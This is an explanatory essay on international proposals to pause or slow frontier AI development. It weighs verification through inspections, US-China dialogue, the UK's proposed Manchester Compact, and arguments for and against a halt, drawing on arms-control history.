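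American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns on 20 September (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). After Trump met President Xi Jinping that week, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its statement, China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The difference in names may be unimportant, but a pause would require the two governments to agree on much harder definitions.

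The incident channel fits the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose, and it could later carry inspection notices. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up centres for exchanging messages to reduce the risk of nuclear war. When the INF Treaty came into force the next year, they used those centres to send the notifications the treaty required.

Other governments have gone further in asking for verification. On 21 September, 22 leaders endorsed a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its demands include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The leaders also ask UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and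 convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

This institution could become the inspecting body that a pause needs. But the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, and the United States, China and Britain have not signed it. It also does not explicitly ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out.

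On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he wanted the G20, which includes the United States and China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter to him from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

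10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public. These principles would support inspections, but they do not limit training or research. The institute will publish proposed international standards before this month's G20 meeting in Miami, and these could begin to supply the missing definitions.

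The timetable is slow compared with AI development. Leaders would agree the compact at a summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A developer that trained a new model every 90 days would finish four more by then. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham accepts the world can't wait that long to act, but that his government will seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. If other governments did the same, none would have the legal powers to carry out the agreement once it was reached.

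Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles to the compact. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Britain may instead start with a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could train inspectors and test procedures on its own data centres. It could not bring about a pause without the United States and China, because most frontier developers are in those two countries.

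### Whether to pause at all

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes developers can build it safely. He is a former biologist and is thinking particularly of medical research, where a long halt could delay treatments that people need now. A slowdown would sacrifice less while still giving safety work time to catch up.

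Martin argues for pacing on practical grounds in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Many people in the industry assume that somebody will eventually build any technology that is possible. If they are right, an indefinite pause cannot hold, but pacing could slow development enough to get safeguards in place first.

Amodei's position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so. Perhaps he calls a pause infeasible only because nobody can yet verify one. If inspectors could confirm that China had stopped, he would have much less reason to fear authoritarian states getting there first. But his other two reasons would remain, so he might still consider a pause undesirable even if Anthropic's conditions were met. Since the June statement says "slow or pause", Anthropic could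 also keep to it by only slowing down. Anyone negotiating with the company should ask it to put in writing what evidence would make it stop completely.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so developers should stop well before that point. If developers wait until they have trained a model that can automate AI research, inspectors will have to control how people use every copy of it, as well as any further training, and more chips will have spread around the world. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, despite drawbacks that they admit include giving up America's lead, leaking some sensitive information and creating powers that a government could abuse.

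Halting large training runs would also be easier to verify than pacing development, an advantage missing from Amodei's argument. To pace development, the United States and China would have to measure how fast each other's models were improving, which METR could do only roughly even with extensive access to Anthropic. Inspectors checking a halt would also see fewer secrets, because nobody would be training a new frontier model. A ban on research would lose much of this advantage.

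The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, wants countries to act without waiting for a treaty. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) argues that they should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, and to keep the limits until research has made it safe. Brakel also wants governments to invest now in the hardware verification that a later deal between the United States and China would need, and warns them not to shield companies from liability in return for the companies accepting inspectors.

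A bill from Sanders and Casar would have the United States halt without waiting for China. Sanders compares the situation to driving towards a cliff, where the driver should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Halting alone would give up some of America's lead, but in Gan's main example the leader can stop for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The United States could use part of that time to negotiate, and its offer would be more credible if its own developers had already stopped. But the bill would keep the halt in place until Congress passed comprehensive rules, which could take longer than the lead lasts.

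Other critics distrust the companies asking for restraint. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by using fear to obtain rules that would favour it. Strict rules can burden small companies more than large ones, and a pause could preserve the leading companies' position. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that developers exaggerate what their models can do. If he is right, warnings about self-improvement may also serve as advertising. Yet Marcus told the US Senate in 2023 that independent scientists should check the companies' systems, and suggested a global organisation for AI safety.

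Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics some evidence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who says the company has supported only one federal bill. That bill would have overridden certain state AI laws and prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. As a test, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei may have trouble finding other backers. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

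Doubts about the companies' motives are a good reason not to let the companies write the definitions and exemptions. Those doubts are a weaker argument against a pause that governments design and verify through inspections, because it would restrict companies equally whatever their motives.

The most pessimistic view is that the United States and China are such bitter rivals that neither would ever allow real inspections. The history of biological weapons control supports this view better than that of missile control. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which had no system of inspections, and then ran an enormous secret programme, partly in laboratories that appeared to be civilian. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the proposed rules, arguing that they would miss cheats while exposing commercial secrets. AI research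 resembles biology in that a small team can do a lot of it in an ordinary building.

Large training runs, like missiles, need scarce equipment and big sites, which makes them easier to monitor than research. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile to each other as the United States and China are now, yet they let each other's inspectors live beside their missile factories. Rivalry alone therefore does not rule out verifying a halt to large training runs, though it may rule out verifying a ban on research.

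China would also want something in return. Amodei proposes that the United States seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, so China might see a pause as a request to stay behind. Congress is considering tighter controls, and an advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) gives at least a couple of the new chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Scher and colleagues would offer members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The United States could therefore offer China more chips for running existing models if the chips stay in monitored data centres, but they would shorten the time China needed to catch up if it later expelled the inspectors.
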